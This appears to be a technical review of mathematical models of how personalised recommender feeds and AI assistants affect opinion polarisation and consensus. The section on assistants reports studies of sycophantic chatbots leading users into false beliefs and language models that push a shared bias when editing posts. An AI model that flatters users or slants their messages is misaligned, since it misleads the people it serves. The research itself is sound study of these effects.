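At w = 0.2 the limit is 0.25, so neither opinion can have more than 62.5% of the population. If the yes majority is larger, even agents with a no feed say yes more than half the time, so their running sums rise and their feeds eventually switch to yes. With fixed signals of +1 and −1, 62.5% was also the majority needed to overrule the opposing half. The outvoted agents in that case kept their no signals permanently, whereas here their feeds learn the new opinion and then reinforce it.

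De Marzo and colleagues checked the limit in 10,000 runs with a thousand agents, c = 100 and w = 0.35, which give a limit of 0.54. The runs that stayed divided ended inside the limit, while those that crossed it went on to reach consensus.

When w is small, "polarised" in this model describes two camps that lean slightly but permanently to opposite sides. At an even split, m is 0 and the camps' average opinions are +w and −w, so at w = 0.2 a member of the yes camp says yes only 60% of the time. The gap between the camps is 2w, the same as when agents average their opinions and half receive a fixed signal of +1 and half −1.

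A single poll cannot distinguish this state from the coin-tossing one, because in both about half the population is on each side. De Marzo and colleagues propose a measure called self-overlap, which is the square of each agent's expected opinion, averaged over all agents. In a large coin-tossing population it is close to zero. With two equal camps it is w², or 0.04 at w = 0.2. Estimating it for real people would require asking the same people repeatedly.

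### Chance imbalance against private history

The outcome depends on whether everybody's signals move towards the same side before each agent builds up a settled history of its own. The calculation is simplest for large c, where an agent's signal follows its leading opinion almost from the first update.

At first an agent's history is mostly chance. After t rounds, random copying has spread the running sums by about √t in either direction. The signal adds a steady push of w per round away from zero, towards whichever side the agent already leans, and so contributes about wt. While the mean opinion is small, the variance of the running sums is

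σ² = t + w²t²

While the first term is larger, chance can still move an agent from a positive sum to a negative one. The second term overtakes the first at t = 1/w². After that, the histories form two separate groups, and few agents cross between them.

Meanwhile, a shared imbalance grows from the initial chance majority of about 1/√N. Agents who copy this slight majority train their signals on it, and the signals then feed it back to them. In their simulations, De Marzo and colleagues found that the mean opinion grows roughly as

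m ≈ ξt/√N

where ξ is a random number between about −1 and +1 that differs from run to run. They took this growth law from the simulations and did not derive it.

The population reaches consensus if the imbalance exceeds w/(1 − w) before the histories separate. Setting t = 1/w² and ξ = 1, the most favourable case, gives the condition 1/(w²√N) > w/(1 − w). Solving for N gives the critical size:

N_c = (1 − w)²/w⁶ for w below 1/2

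When w is 1/2 or more, the limit w/(1 − w) is at least 1, and no majority can win over an agent whose history has settled. Everyone must then agree before the histories separate, so 1/(w²√N) has to reach 1:

N_c = 1/w⁴ for w of 1/2 or more

At w = 0.2, for example, the histories separate after about 25 rounds. By then, the imbalance in a population of 10,000 can have reached 25/100 = 0.25, exactly the limit. In a population of a million it has reached at most 0.025, and the two camps are permanent.

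| Outside weight w | Rounds until histories separate | Largest majority in a polarised state | Critical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 56% | 810,000 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 62.5% | 10,000 |
| 0.35 | 8 | 77% | about 230 |
| 0.5 | 4 | no limit | 16 |

A smaller outside weight w helps consensus by giving the imbalance more time to grow and by lowering the majority needed to convert the other side. Halving w from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore multiplies the critical population size by 81.

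De Marzo and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times for each combination of N and w, with c = 100, and counted how many runs reached consensus. As N grew, the share fell from nearly all to nearly none around the predicted sizes. The fall was gradual because the outcome of each run depends on the random factor ξ. A population of size N reaches consensus only if |ξ| exceeds √(N/N_c), so even at a quarter of the critical size, runs with |ξ| below one half stay divided.

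De Marzo and colleagues conclude that polarisation is avoidable only if the outside weight, w, is small and the population is below the critical size. That size depends heavily on w. Taken literally, the formula puts it above eight billion, roughly everyone alive, once w falls below about 0.022. A feed that determines one opinion update in fifty would therefore be too weak to split the world's population, while one that determines one in five would split a small town.

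The formula also assumes that the population starts evenly split. A chance imbalance shrinks as N grows, but a real initial majority does not. If 75% of the population say yes at the start and w is 0.1, the majority is far above the 56% limit, and everyone can end up saying yes however large N is.

### Learning signals can help consensus

Signals that learn from past opinions make a chance majority tend to grow, which it does not do in the plain voter model. In runs with 500 agents, De Marzo and colleagues found that consensus came sooner when agents gave the outside signal a small weight, w, than when there was no signal. The difference should increase with population size. Starting from an even split, half a million voters need about 350,000 rounds to reach consensus without signals, whereas with fast-learning signals and w = 0.1 the outcome is largely settled after about a hundred.

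Learning signals also hinder consensus less than random ones. In a population of a thousand agents with w = 0.1, coin-toss signals keep opinion close to an even split, because this weight is about fifty times the threshold. If the signals learn quickly, the population usually reaches consensus, because a thousand is far below the critical size of 810,000. Coin tosses keep producing dissenters, but learning signals stop, because each further yes from an agent divides the odds of a no signal by c.

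The effect of personalisation in this model therefore depends on what it is compared with. A learning feed can prevent a consensus that would eventually have formed without any feed. In small and medium-sized populations, it can also produce a consensus that random outside influences would have prevented.

### Slower learning

A signal with c only slightly above 1 takes much longer to pick a side. Write c = 1 + δ, with δ small. For roughly the first 2/δ rounds the signals are practically coin tosses. After that, the average of the running sums grows in proportion to e^(δt/2), starting from a chance value that is smaller in larger populations. The variance of the running sums grows as

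σ² = (e^(wδt) − 1)/(wδ)

and does not depend on N. An agent's signal becomes clearly one-sided once its running sum is around 1/δ. If the average reaches that value first, all the signals favour the same side and the population quickly agrees. This takes (1/δ) ln(N/2δ) rounds. If the standard deviation σ gets there first, after ln(1 + w/δ)/(wδ) rounds, some signals have settled on yes and others on no. The two times are equal at

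N = 2δ(1 + w/δ)^(1/w)

This is the critical size when w is at least 1/2. With δ = 0.01 and w = 0.5, it is 0.02 × 51², or about 52, and the camps take almost 800 rounds to form. With a fast-learning signal, the critical size is 16 and the camps form in about four rounds.

For smaller w the formula gives only a lower bound, because a majority can still win over agents whose signals have begun to turn against it. De Marzo and colleagues give another lower bound here, which is about 327,000 at w = 0.2 and δ = 0.01. With fast learning, the critical size at the same weight is 10,000, so slowing the signal down raises the critical size more than thirtyfold. Another set of simulations, with δ = 0.01 and 1,000 runs per setting, agreed reasonably well with the slow-learning predictions and again showed a gradual crossover.

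Faster learning makes consensus harder. But small populations can still agree even if c is infinite and the signal always repeats each agent's leading opinion, because that opinion changes easily in the first few rounds.

### More than two opinions

*Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model* (Iannelli, De Marzo and Castellano, 2022) extended the model to M opinions, such as parties or football clubs. The signal suggests opinion k with a probability proportional to c raised to the number of times the agent has held k. When c is large, the signal always suggests the opinion the agent has held most often.

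Starnini and colleagues report that in the plain voter model, reaching consensus takes only 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times as long with an unlimited number of opinions as with two. When signals learn from past opinions, the division can last, and the result is often fragmentation rather than polarisation because several clusters may survive. With M opinions, by the same reasoning as before, the division is stable if, when the histories separate, the most popular opinion's share of the population exceeds the average share, 1/M, by less than w/(1 − w).

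Iannelli and colleagues expressed the result as a threshold weight, above which consensus fails. For large N it is approximately

2(M⁵N)^(−1/8) if M is far below N^(1/3)

1.3(M²N)^(−1/5) if M is between N^(1/3) and N, and far from both

Both expressions fall towards zero as N grows, so any outside weight above zero prevents consensus in a large enough population. The decline is slow, however. With 20 opinions, the threshold is about 0.055 for a million agents and 0.023 for a billion.

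The simulations support only part of this. With 20 opinions, they agreed well with the formula for large N. With 200 opinions, the threshold fell with N at the predicted rate, but its value differed from the prediction. The theory failed when every agent started with its own opinion (M = N), because the simulated thresholds did not change with N as the predicted 4/√N does. The prediction can still be close for a particular N. With 10,000 agents and 10,000 opinions, the predicted threshold is 0.04. In the simulations, consensus still formed at w = 0.04, some runs stayed divided at 0.05, and none reached consensus at 0.08.

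The two papers also disagree about how quickly the threshold falls as the population grows. For two opinions, inverting the critical-size formula gives a threshold weight that declines roughly as N^(−1/6), while the later paper gives N^(−1/8) for a fixed number of opinions. Both results rest on growth laws fitted to simulations, with the imbalance growing in proportion to t in the earlier paper and t^(3/2) in the later one. The papers also use different conventions for when the histories count as separate. Because of these differences, applying Iannelli and colleagues' formula to two opinions, although they derived it for large M, would give a critical size of 800 million at w = 0.1 instead of 810,000. The finding that larger populations are harder to unite is much better established than any particular critical size.

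### How strongly the feed reinforces the past

The formula for P makes reinforcement very strong. If an agent says yes 60% of the time, its running sum is about 20 after 100 updates and about 200 after 1,000. For any c above 1, the odds of a yes signal therefore grow without limit, and an agent that leans only slightly towards yes ends up seeing nothing but yes signals.

A feed could instead match the proportions in a user's history and show this agent 60% yes posts. *The effect of Collaborative–Filtering based Recommendation Algorithms on Opinion Polarization* (Bellina, Castellano and colleagues, 2023) studies how much this choice matters in a related model, in which N users repeatedly click on one of M items. A collaborative filtering algorithm recommends items that similar users have clicked. The exponent α sets how much more the most similar users count than the others. The algorithm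 also raises click counts to the power β, so a higher β favours items with many past clicks more strongly.

When α is very large, each user's recommendations depend only on that user's own past, as in De Marzo and colleagues' model. The outcome is then as follows:

- If β is below 1, early preferences fade and the user ends up clicking on all items equally.
- If β is exactly 1, the user settles on a lasting mixture of items, which differs from person to person.
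- If β is above 1, the user ends up with a single item.

Reinforcement locks people into an item only if it is stronger than proportional. With α below 1 and β above 1, all users end up with the same item. With α above 1, the group can split, and the chance of consensus falls rapidly as the number of users grows. As α becomes very large, this chance approaches M^(1−N), the probability that N people who each pick one of M items at random all pick the same one. For two items and ten users, that is 1 in 512.

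In this model too, larger groups are harder to unite, but only if the algorithm reinforces strongly and relies mostly on similar users. The model has no social network, so users influence each other only through recommendations. It does not show what would happen if voter-model agents received a proportional feed, and De Marzo and colleagues leave other forms of the signal as an open question.

### Memory that fades

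Both models assume that the algorithm uses all of an agent's past opinions, and Bellina and colleagues name a limited memory as an important next step. A rough calculation suggests what effect it would have. Over L updates in an evenly split population, an agent's opinions lean towards its camp by a total of about wL, while chance adds fluctuations of about √L. The lean stands out only if L is larger than about 1/w². At w = 0.1, a signal based on the last 1,000 opinions would point to the wrong camp less than 0.1% of the time. One based on the last 25 would do so about 31% of the time, and each error would start pushing the agent towards the other camp. With a short memory, agents should therefore keep changing camps, though the population as a whole might stay divided.

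Published variants with fading memory use different rules and reach different results. De Marzo and colleagues regard their model as similar to the one in *Ordering dynamics in the voter model with aging* (Peralta, Khalil and Toral, 2019), in which the probability that an agent updates depends on how long it has held its current opinion. According to Starnini and colleagues, opinions coexist if agents become more likely to update with time. If agents instead grow more stubborn, the population either reaches consensus or freezes in a divided state, depending on how fast the probability of updating falls and on its final value.

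*Phase transitions, memory and frustration in a Sznajd-like model with synchronous updating* uses a different kind of memory. Its agents sit on a grid and adopt the opinion of neighbouring pairs who agree. An agent under conflicting pressure adopts the opinion it has held most often over a limited number of recent steps. The population reaches consensus only if one side starts with a large enough lead, and the lead it needs depends on grid size and memory length. The simulations suggest that an infinitely large grid would never reach consensus. Population size therefore matters even when memory is short and agents interact only with their neighbours, although this model has no separate feed.

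Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *A generalized voter model with time-decaying memory on a multilayer network*, found that fading memory makes consensus harder. However, their agents remember pressure from others, not their own past opinions. Forgetting that pressure weakens social influence, so the result has little bearing on a feed whose memory of a user's past opinions fades.

### Who counts as the population

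The critical size applies to a population in which all agents can influence one another directly. A platform may have a billion users, but each hears from a few hundred people at most, so it is unclear which number to put into the formula.

In a large population made up of communities of 1,000 people, with few links between them and w = 0.2, each community would be well below the critical size of 10,000, so most could reach internal agreement before their members' histories settled. Chance would lead some communities to yes and others to no, and the feeds would then help to preserve the difference. The population would be polarised between communities, but members would rarely meet disagreement. If the communities were well connected, the relevant size would be closer to that of the whole population, and people would disagree within each community.

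De Marzo and colleagues did not simulate other networks. Starnini and colleagues report that in the noisy voter model, large differences in how many contacts people have shift the threshold between near-consensus and an even split. They also describe work on other algorithm models in which feeds that reinforce existing views polarise structured networks most easily, but unequal numbers of contacts can counteract this polarisation.

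### A baseline with no pull towards the majority

Iannelli and colleagues point out that voter dynamics is "extremely favorable to the establishment of consensus". They consider their result more striking because even a weak personal signal disrupts a process that otherwise always ends in agreement.

Much of the dependence on population size comes from the baseline voter model, which reaches consensus only through chance. Chance is weak in a large population, as the coin-toss threshold of 2/N shows. When agents respond to the majority instead of copying one person, as in the yes-or-no model with fixed signals, the threshold does not depend on N. A learning signal would probably still lead to a critical size under such a rule, because a chance lead takes time to grow and the agents' histories separate in the meantime. But the lead would grow by a constant factor each round instead of in proportion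 to time, so the critical size would probably be much larger.

Aging, in which agents become less likely to change an opinion the longer they have held it, has a similar effect on the noisy voter model. Without aging, the near-consensus state disappears as the population grows towards infinity. Starnini and colleagues report that with aging, the transition remains even in an infinite population, so a majority can last if the noise is weak enough. They also note that a voter model with aging can be equivalent to one without it in which agents respond disproportionately to larger majorities. Applying a critical population size to real people would therefore require knowing whether they copy individuals or follow majorities, and how much weight they give their feeds.

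## Recommendations that follow a changing opinion

In the voter model with learning signals, the feed learns directly from an agent's expressed yes or no. A real recommender has only a record of clicks, and people can change their views by degrees. Another family of models, mostly by control engineers, therefore puts opinions on a scale and describes a loop in which the recommender picks an item, the user reacts, and the user's opinion moves before the next item arrives.

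### Once round the loop

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled one user of a news service that carries only two kinds of item, fully in favour of some policy (+1) or fully against it (−1). The user's starting opinion x(0) lies between −1 and +1 and continues to act as a prejudice. After receiving item u(t), the user has the opinion

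x(t+1) = α·x(0) + β·x(t) + γ·u(t)

where α, β and γ are the weights of the prejudice, the current opinion and the new item, and add up to 1. The probability of a click is

½ + ½·x(t)·u(t)

For each kind of item, the recommender records the share of past recommendations that got a click. It shows the kind with the higher share with probability 1 − ε and the other kind with probability ε, which keeps both records up to date.

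One of the published simulations uses α = 0.15, β = 0.70, γ = 0.15 and ε = 0.05, with a user who starts at +0.30. One trip round the loop then looks like this:

1. The user would click on a +1 item with probability 0.65 and on a −1 item with probability 0.35.
2. If the +1 items have the better record so far, the recommender shows another one with probability 0.95.
3. That item moves the opinion to 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.405.
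4. The probability of a click on the next +1 item is now about 0.70.

Rossi and colleagues assume that a headline alone can influence someone, so the user's opinion moves whether or not they click. All news influences this user equally, and confirmation bias affects only their clicks, so the bias can affect the opinion only through the recommender. If the recommender chose items at random, the opinion would drift towards the middle and settle around +0.15.

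### One user and a feed built for clicks

If one kind of item keeps the better record, the average item the user receives is +(1 − 2ε) or −(1 − 2ε), and the opinion settles on average at

[α·x(0) ± γ(1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ)

In the example, this is either +0.60 or −0.30. The weight β of the current opinion affects only how quickly the opinion settles. The result is the same compromise between an innate opinion and a fixed signal as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, with an outside weight w of γ/(α + γ), here 0.5, except that which signal the user gets now depends partly on chance.

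A user who began mildly in favour can therefore end up mildly against. The recommender begins with one item of each kind, in random order, and there is a 13% chance that the user clicks only on the −1 item. The recommender then shows more −1 items, the user's opinion falls, and once it is below zero, the −1 items do attract more clicks. An early lead can also reverse. In one run, the −1 items dominated at first but the +1 items dominated by the end. Rossi and colleagues calculate that both outcomes are possible if the prejudice lies within ±(γ/α)(1 − 2ε). For a more stubborn user, with α = 0.20 and γ = 0.10, this range is ±0.45. In simulations with 1,000 runs per starting opinion, users outside the range ended up on the side they started on, as predicted.

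For most parameter values, the majority of runs produced an opinion more extreme than the prejudice. Increasing ε reduces the effect, but it also reduces clicks. The formulas give these values for the user who starts at +0.30 and receives mostly +1 items:

| Chance of showing the less successful item (ε) | Average opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.60 | 77% |
| 0.20 | +0.45 | 64% |
| 0.50 (random feed) | +0.15 | 50% |

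An increase from 0.05 to 0.20 removes a third of the feed's effect on the user's opinion and half of the additional clicks. The additional clicks fall by a larger share because they depend both on how one-sided the feed is and on how extreme the user has become.

The drift to extremes occurs because the recommender maximises clicks and the stock of news contains no moderate items; both are needed. The user has no contacts, so social influence does not contribute. Adding moderate news would not be enough to stop the drift if the same click formula applied to it, because a user at +0.30 would click on an item matching their own opinion with a probability of only 0.545, compared with 0.65 for an item at +1.

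### Large individual shifts in an unchanged population

Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, kept the same rule for opinions but let news items take any position and made the recommender's reward higher the closer an item is to the user's opinion. The recommender repeats the item that has earned the highest reward so far and tries a new random one every T steps. The model has many users, who start with different opinions and do not influence one another.

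This model does not favour extreme items, but the feed can still move people a long way. Suppose a user has almost no prejudice and the first item is far from their opinion. The opinion moves towards the item, so the reward rises. With β = 0.7, four steps close about 76% of the gap. A new item replaces the old one only if it is closer to the user's opinion, which is now unlikely. A good match between a feed and its user may therefore mean that the user has adapted to the feed.

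In the simplest case, the recommender never tries a second item, and each opinion settles at (1 − w)·x(0) + w·u, where u is the random first item and w is again γ/(α + γ). If the starting opinions and the items have the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the final opinions have a standard deviation of σ√((1 − w)² + w²). The typical (root-mean-square) change in an individual's opinion is √2·wσ.

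| Outside weight w | Final spread of opinions | Typical individual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.71σ | 0.71σ |
| 0.9 | 0.91σ | 1.27σ |
| 1 | σ | 1.41σ |

At w = 1, the final distribution of opinions is exactly the same as at the start, although each user's final opinion is unrelated to their original one and half of the users have changed sides.

Polls that question a new sample of people each time measure only the distribution of opinions, so they would miss individual changes that leave the distribution the same. A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, would detect these changes. Attributing them to the feed would also require a comparison group with a different feed, because people change their minds for other reasons and sometimes answer inconsistently. Stable poll results are therefore weak evidence that feeds have no influence, but better evidence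 against growing polarisation, which is a property of the distribution.

The changes cancel out only if the available items are distributed like the population's opinions. In another simulation by Lanzetti and colleagues, 5,000 users started with opinions spread evenly between 0 and 2, while the items clustered around 0. After 50 steps, most users' opinions had moved down, shifting the whole distribution towards the items. The difference between individual and population changes also shrank as users gave more weight to their prejudices.

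A polarised stock of news does not necessarily polarise these users either. In one run, the items clustered around −1 and +1, users had no prejudice, and the recommender tried something new every third step. Opinions formed a single, roughly bell-shaped distribution because most users kept receiving items from both sides. If every item were chosen at random, the spread of opinions in that setting (β = 0.8) would be a third of that of the items.

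### Many users and a limited choice of items

The two models differ in how many positions the news can take. Davidson and Ye (2025) varied this number in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*. Each of their 500 users watches part of an item and can like, dislike or ignore it. Likes depend on how close the item is to the user's opinion. Watch time depends on the product of the user's and the item's positions, so a user at +0.4 watches 88% of an item at +1, 69% of an item at +0.4 and 50% of a neutral one. The longer users watch, the further their opinions move. The recommender scores each item by the user's likes and watch time and by the item's recent popularity among all users. Users affect one another only through this popularity.

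Davidson and Ye ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps and measured polarisation by the average distance from the mean opinion. The results depended strongly on the number of positions, which were evenly spaced from −1 to +1:

- With two positions, users split into extreme camps, and both likes and watch time exceeded 90% of the maximum.
- With three to nine, polarisation fell. One item, often the neutral one, went viral and drew opinions towards it.
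- With eleven or more, the feed had something close to almost everyone's starting opinion, and the distribution changed little.

With eleven positions, polarisation increased when popularity made up less than half of an item's score, particularly if most users started out moderate. It fell when popularity made up more than half, because users were then in effect all receiving the same signal.

In this model, opinions drift to extremes because of the watch-time rule combined with a recommender that relies mainly on each user's own record. Viral items reduce polarisation because likes depend only on closeness, and an item in the middle is close to the most people. If anger also attracted engagement, the most popular item could be divisive. Davidson and Ye acknowledge as a limitation that their formula gives neutral items low watch time even among neutral users.

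### Messages that lose influence with distance

The recommenders so far respond to users without trying to move them anywhere. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, gave theirs a target of +1 and let users influence one another. In their model, a message has less effect the further it is from the recipient's opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − w)·Pᵢ(t) + w·uᵢ·exp(−s(uᵢ − xᵢ)²)

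Pᵢ is again the average opinion of user i's contacts, uᵢ is the message, and s is the rate at which influence fades with distance. At s = 4, a message keeps 37% of its strength at a distance of 0.5 and 2% at a distance of 1.

Suppose first that everyone receives the same message. At u = 0.5, the whole population settles at +0.5 wherever it starts. When u is above about 0.78, the population has two stable outcomes. Solving the equation for u = 0.9 shows that a population that shares one opinion moves up to +0.9 if it starts above roughly +0.55, and ends near +0.05 if it starts lower. The stronger message is therefore much less effective than the mild one for sceptical people, and can push them away from the target.

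This result depends on a questionable detail. When a message is too distant to influence a user, the last term of the equation becomes zero, so the user gives weight w to a neutral opinion instead of keeping their own. If ignored messages left people's opinions unchanged, the population would move towards the broadcast position, perhaps extremely slowly, and the second outcome would disappear.

With personal messages, the recommender can send each user whatever has the strongest pull at that moment, which is

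u = x/2 + √(x²/4 + 1/(2s)), up to a maximum of 1

At s = 4, a neutral user receives a message at +0.35, a user at +0.5 receives one at +0.68, and users at +0.875 or above receive one at +1. Grünter and colleagues prove that this strategy brings everyone to +1 from any starting point, and that no other sequence of messages does so faster. If the recommender is unsure how quickly influence fades, it can assume the fastest plausible rate and still bring everyone to +1, but more slowly.

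Personalisation here produces consensus because all the messages move people toward the same opinion. The outcome is extreme because the recommender's target is extreme. The method requires knowing each person's opinion, which a platform can only estimate.

### Variety and its cost

In several of these models, a more varied feed counteracts the drift to extremes. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, a tutorial by De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), illustrates this drift with opinions between 0 and 1. The recommender always shows items at 1 to users above 0.5 and items at 0 to everyone else. Two groups, one starting between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other between 0.5 and 0.7, therefore end up at opposite extremes. The users do not influence one another, so the recommender's all-or-nothing rule causes the split.

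The remedy is to show a random item between 0 and 1 with probability ε. The average item is then 1 − ε/2 for users in the upper group and ε/2 for users in the lower group. At ε = 0.2, opinions fluctuate around 0.9 and 0.1, provided that single items have too little influence to move users across the middle. Making a fifth of the feed random therefore narrows the final gap between the groups by only about a fifth.

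De Pasquale and colleagues ran a simulation of 100 users over 30 steps, repeated it 200 times, and found that greater variety reduced both polarisation and engagement. They call random selection crude and suggest a better method, in which the recommender ranks items by relevance but must give each viewpoint a minimum amount of visibility. Places near the top of the list count for more. The recommender can then choose an opposing item that suits the user in other respects, such as a political article about the user's favourite sport, which should reduce engagement less than a random item would.

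The trade-off assumes that people engage only with what they agree with, but De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people also engage with material that offends them. The platform might then lose no engagement by showing opposing items, but these would not necessarily bring opinions closer, since an offended user's opinion may move away from the message.

They also warn that varied feeds may achieve little if a person's contacts all hold the same view. Some recent designs therefore include the social network. In *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) describe a recommender that minimises a long-run objective function, which favours items close to users' opinions and penalises polarisation. These two aims need careful balancing. According to *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation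 Systems over Social Networks* (2026), if the function loses a mathematical property called positivity, minimising it no longer guarantees stable opinions, and a best recommendation may not exist.

### Assistants fitted to the user

An assistant based on a language model can personalise more than a feed can, because it can write a new message for each user. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, with language models playing both the people and the assistant. The simulated people talked to one another and to the assistant, and rated each statement on a five-point scale. The assistant had instructions to agree, disagree or stay neutral. It received the user's answer, a profile with characteristics such as religion, or no information about the user.

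After seven rounds, the researchers compared the average ratings with those from discussions without an assistant. In mixed groups, a disagreeing assistant changed the average by 0.12 points if it knew nothing about the user, 0.10 if it knew only the user's answer, and 0.21 if it had the profile. The profile also increased the effect of an agreeing assistant, though by less, and made no significant difference to the effect of a neutral one. A neutral assistant had more effect in like-minded groups (0.12) than in mixed ones (0.07). Grisold and Schneider attribute this to the assistant moderating views that members would otherwise reinforce in each other.

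These effects are small for a five-point scale. They are also averages of absolute differences, which would be above zero by chance alone and do not show whether opinions moved apart. The simulation supports the idea that a profile makes an assistant more persuasive, but it provides little evidence about polarisation. Any drift to extremes in the like-minded groups came from the simulated people reinforcing one another.

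An assistant that always agrees would resemble a learning signal. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes earlier work in which a flattering chatbot could lead even an ideally rational user into false beliefs, and adds social contacts to this kind of model. Beliefs drift in the model because it assumes that the assistant flatters. An experiment with real participants gives reason for caution about the effects of such flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), conversations with a chatbot made people's decisions converge, although 82.3% of surveyed experts had predicted otherwise for a chatbot that tends to agree with its users.

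### Assistants that share a bias

Assistants can also alter what people say to each other. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The edits still shifted the opinions expressed. In one of the two datasets, Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to every topic except atheism. Models from different developers mostly shifted opinions in the same direction.

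To study the consequences, the researchers extended the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and an assistant edits every post before others read it:

xᵢ(t+1) = k·xᵢ(0) + (1 − k)·[m·Pᵢ(t) + (1 − m)·ν]

Here k is the weight of the innate opinion, ν is the position towards which the assistant pulls every post, and 1 − m is the strength of that pull. The assistant acts like an additional contact of every user whose opinion is always ν. Users do influence one another, which allows the bias to accumulate. If everyone has the same k and any two people influence each other equally, the population's average opinion shifts by

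(1 − k) / [k + (1 − k)(1 − m)]

times the bias that a single round of editing would introduce.

If the average innate opinion is 0.4, ν is 0.8, m is 0.9 and k is 0.1, one round of editing raises the average by only 0.04, but the eventual shift is 0.19. A population that leaned against therefore ends up in favour, at 0.59. The shift grows because the assistant edits every message in every round, whereas with fixed signals a bias shared by all feeds shifted the mean by exactly its own size.

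Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated a Twitter network of about 80,000 accounts, using edits estimated from the real models. When 60% of users adopted the assistant, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

A shared bias of this kind moves everyone towards ν, which can bring segregated groups closer together, rather than pushing people to opposite extremes. For two groups whose members take 90% of their social input from their own side, a bias with the parameters above reduces the gap between the groups from 36% to 28% of the difference between their innate opinions.

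The direction of the bias can depend on a platform's instructions to its AI assistant. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the prompt behind X's "Explain this post" feature on 78 posts about abortion and found that the assistant, Grok, supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. They traced this mainly to one guideline telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. Without that guideline, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

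## Feeds that select which people are heard

On a social network, a feed that favours like-minded posts mainly changes whose opinions a person hears. In the two-group model with fixed signals, such a feed raises h, the share of social input that comes from an agent's own side, which widens the gap between the groups. But agents in that model always move towards what they hear. If people respond to agreement or disagreement in other ways, the same feed can have a much stronger effect or the opposite effect.

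### One feed, three responses

Take two equal camps with mild opinions of +0.3 and −0.3 on a scale from −1 to +1, and no outside signal. In every round each person reads one post, which comes from their own camp with probability h. Here are three ways in which readers might respond:

- **Assimilation:** the reader moves a tenth of the way towards the author's opinion.
- **Reinforcement:** the reader treats the post as an argument for the author's side and moves a tenth of the way towards that end of the scale, so even a mild ally makes the reader more extreme.
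- **Repulsion:** the reader moves a tenth of the way towards an author less than 0.5 away, and the same fraction of the distance away from anyone further off, but never beyond ±1.

The gap between the camps is 0.6 at the start. After 20 rounds, the average effect of each rule is as follows.

| Response | Even feed (h = 0.5) | Like-minded feed (h = 0.9) | Own camp only (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
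| Reinforcement | 0.07 | 1.48 | 1.83 |
| Repulsion | 2.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Under assimilation, posts from a reader's own camp change nothing, because everyone in the camp already agrees. Posts from the other camp shrink the gap between the camps by 10% per round with the even feed and by 2% with the like-minded one, so the like-minded feed only delays agreement.

Under reinforcement, opinions in the positive camp move towards 2h − 1, where arguments from the two sides balance. This point is 0 for an even feed (h = 0.5) and +0.8 at h = 0.9. At h = 0.65 it is +0.3, where the positive camp already is, so the camps don't move.

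Under repulsion, posts from the other camp widen the gap. With the even feed, the gap grows by 10% per round, and the camps reach opposite ends of the scale after 13 rounds. With the like-minded feed, it grows by 2% per round, and they take 61 rounds. A feed that hides the other camp completely leaves the gap at 0.6 under both assimilation and repulsion, so it does harm in the first case by preventing the camps from converging, and protects in the second by preventing them from moving further apart.

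### Assimilation: slower agreement and separate clusters

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, proved that if agents only average opinions, disagreement across a network never rises from one round to the next, even if almost all ties connect like-minded people. They measured disagreement by adding up the squared difference in opinion across every tie, weighted by the strength of the tie. The result also holds when some agents never change their minds.

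The theorem compares the end of the process with its beginning, so it doesn't rule out a large difference between two feeds. Chitra and Musco added an administrator to their Friedkin–Johnsen model. The administrator repeatedly adjusts the strength of ties to reduce disagreement between connected users, as a platform might do to keep them engaged. On networks from Reddit and Twitter, shifting 40% of the total tie strength raised the variance of opinions more than fortyfold, which puts opinions a little over six times as far apart. The increase looks so large partly because opinions were close together before the administrator intervened. Even afterwards, they stayed within the range of people's innate opinions. A small change to the administrator's objective greatly reduced the effect and raised disagreement between connected users by at most 5%.

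With yes-or-no opinions, a feed that favours like-minded posts can even bring a population closer to consensus. In *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation*, Perra and Rocha (2019) compared four ways of filling a user's timeline: a random selection of posts, the oldest first, the newest first, or those that match the user's current opinion first. They simulated networks of 100,000 users who each hold opinion A or B. When users become active, they post their opinion and read up to 20 posts from their friends. Each active user then adopts the opinion in one of those posts, chosen at random, as in the voter model. If 30% of the posts favour A, the user adopts A with probability 0.3.

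When opinions started evenly split, the overall shares hardly changed in 500 steps under any of these feeds. When A started with 20% of users, it kept that share under the random and time-ordered feeds. Under the opinion-matched feed, its share fell to 6–9%, depending on the network.

Suppose every user has 40 posts waiting, of which 8 favour A and 32 favour B. With a random feed, switches in the two directions cancel out, as in the voter model. With the matched feed, the majority's 32 posts are enough to fill a B user's timeline of 20, so B users see only B posts and never switch. A users see all 8 posts for A, but B posts fill the other 12 places, so 60% of A users switch.

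Like-minded neighbourhoods formed in networks where a user's friends tend to know each other. The matched feed generally produced the most of these neighbourhoods, but the other feeds produced them too. When timelines held only five posts, the random and newest-first feeds had a stronger effect than the matched feed. Copying from a close-knit circle of friends is therefore enough to create like-minded neighbourhoods, even when the feed does not match opinions.

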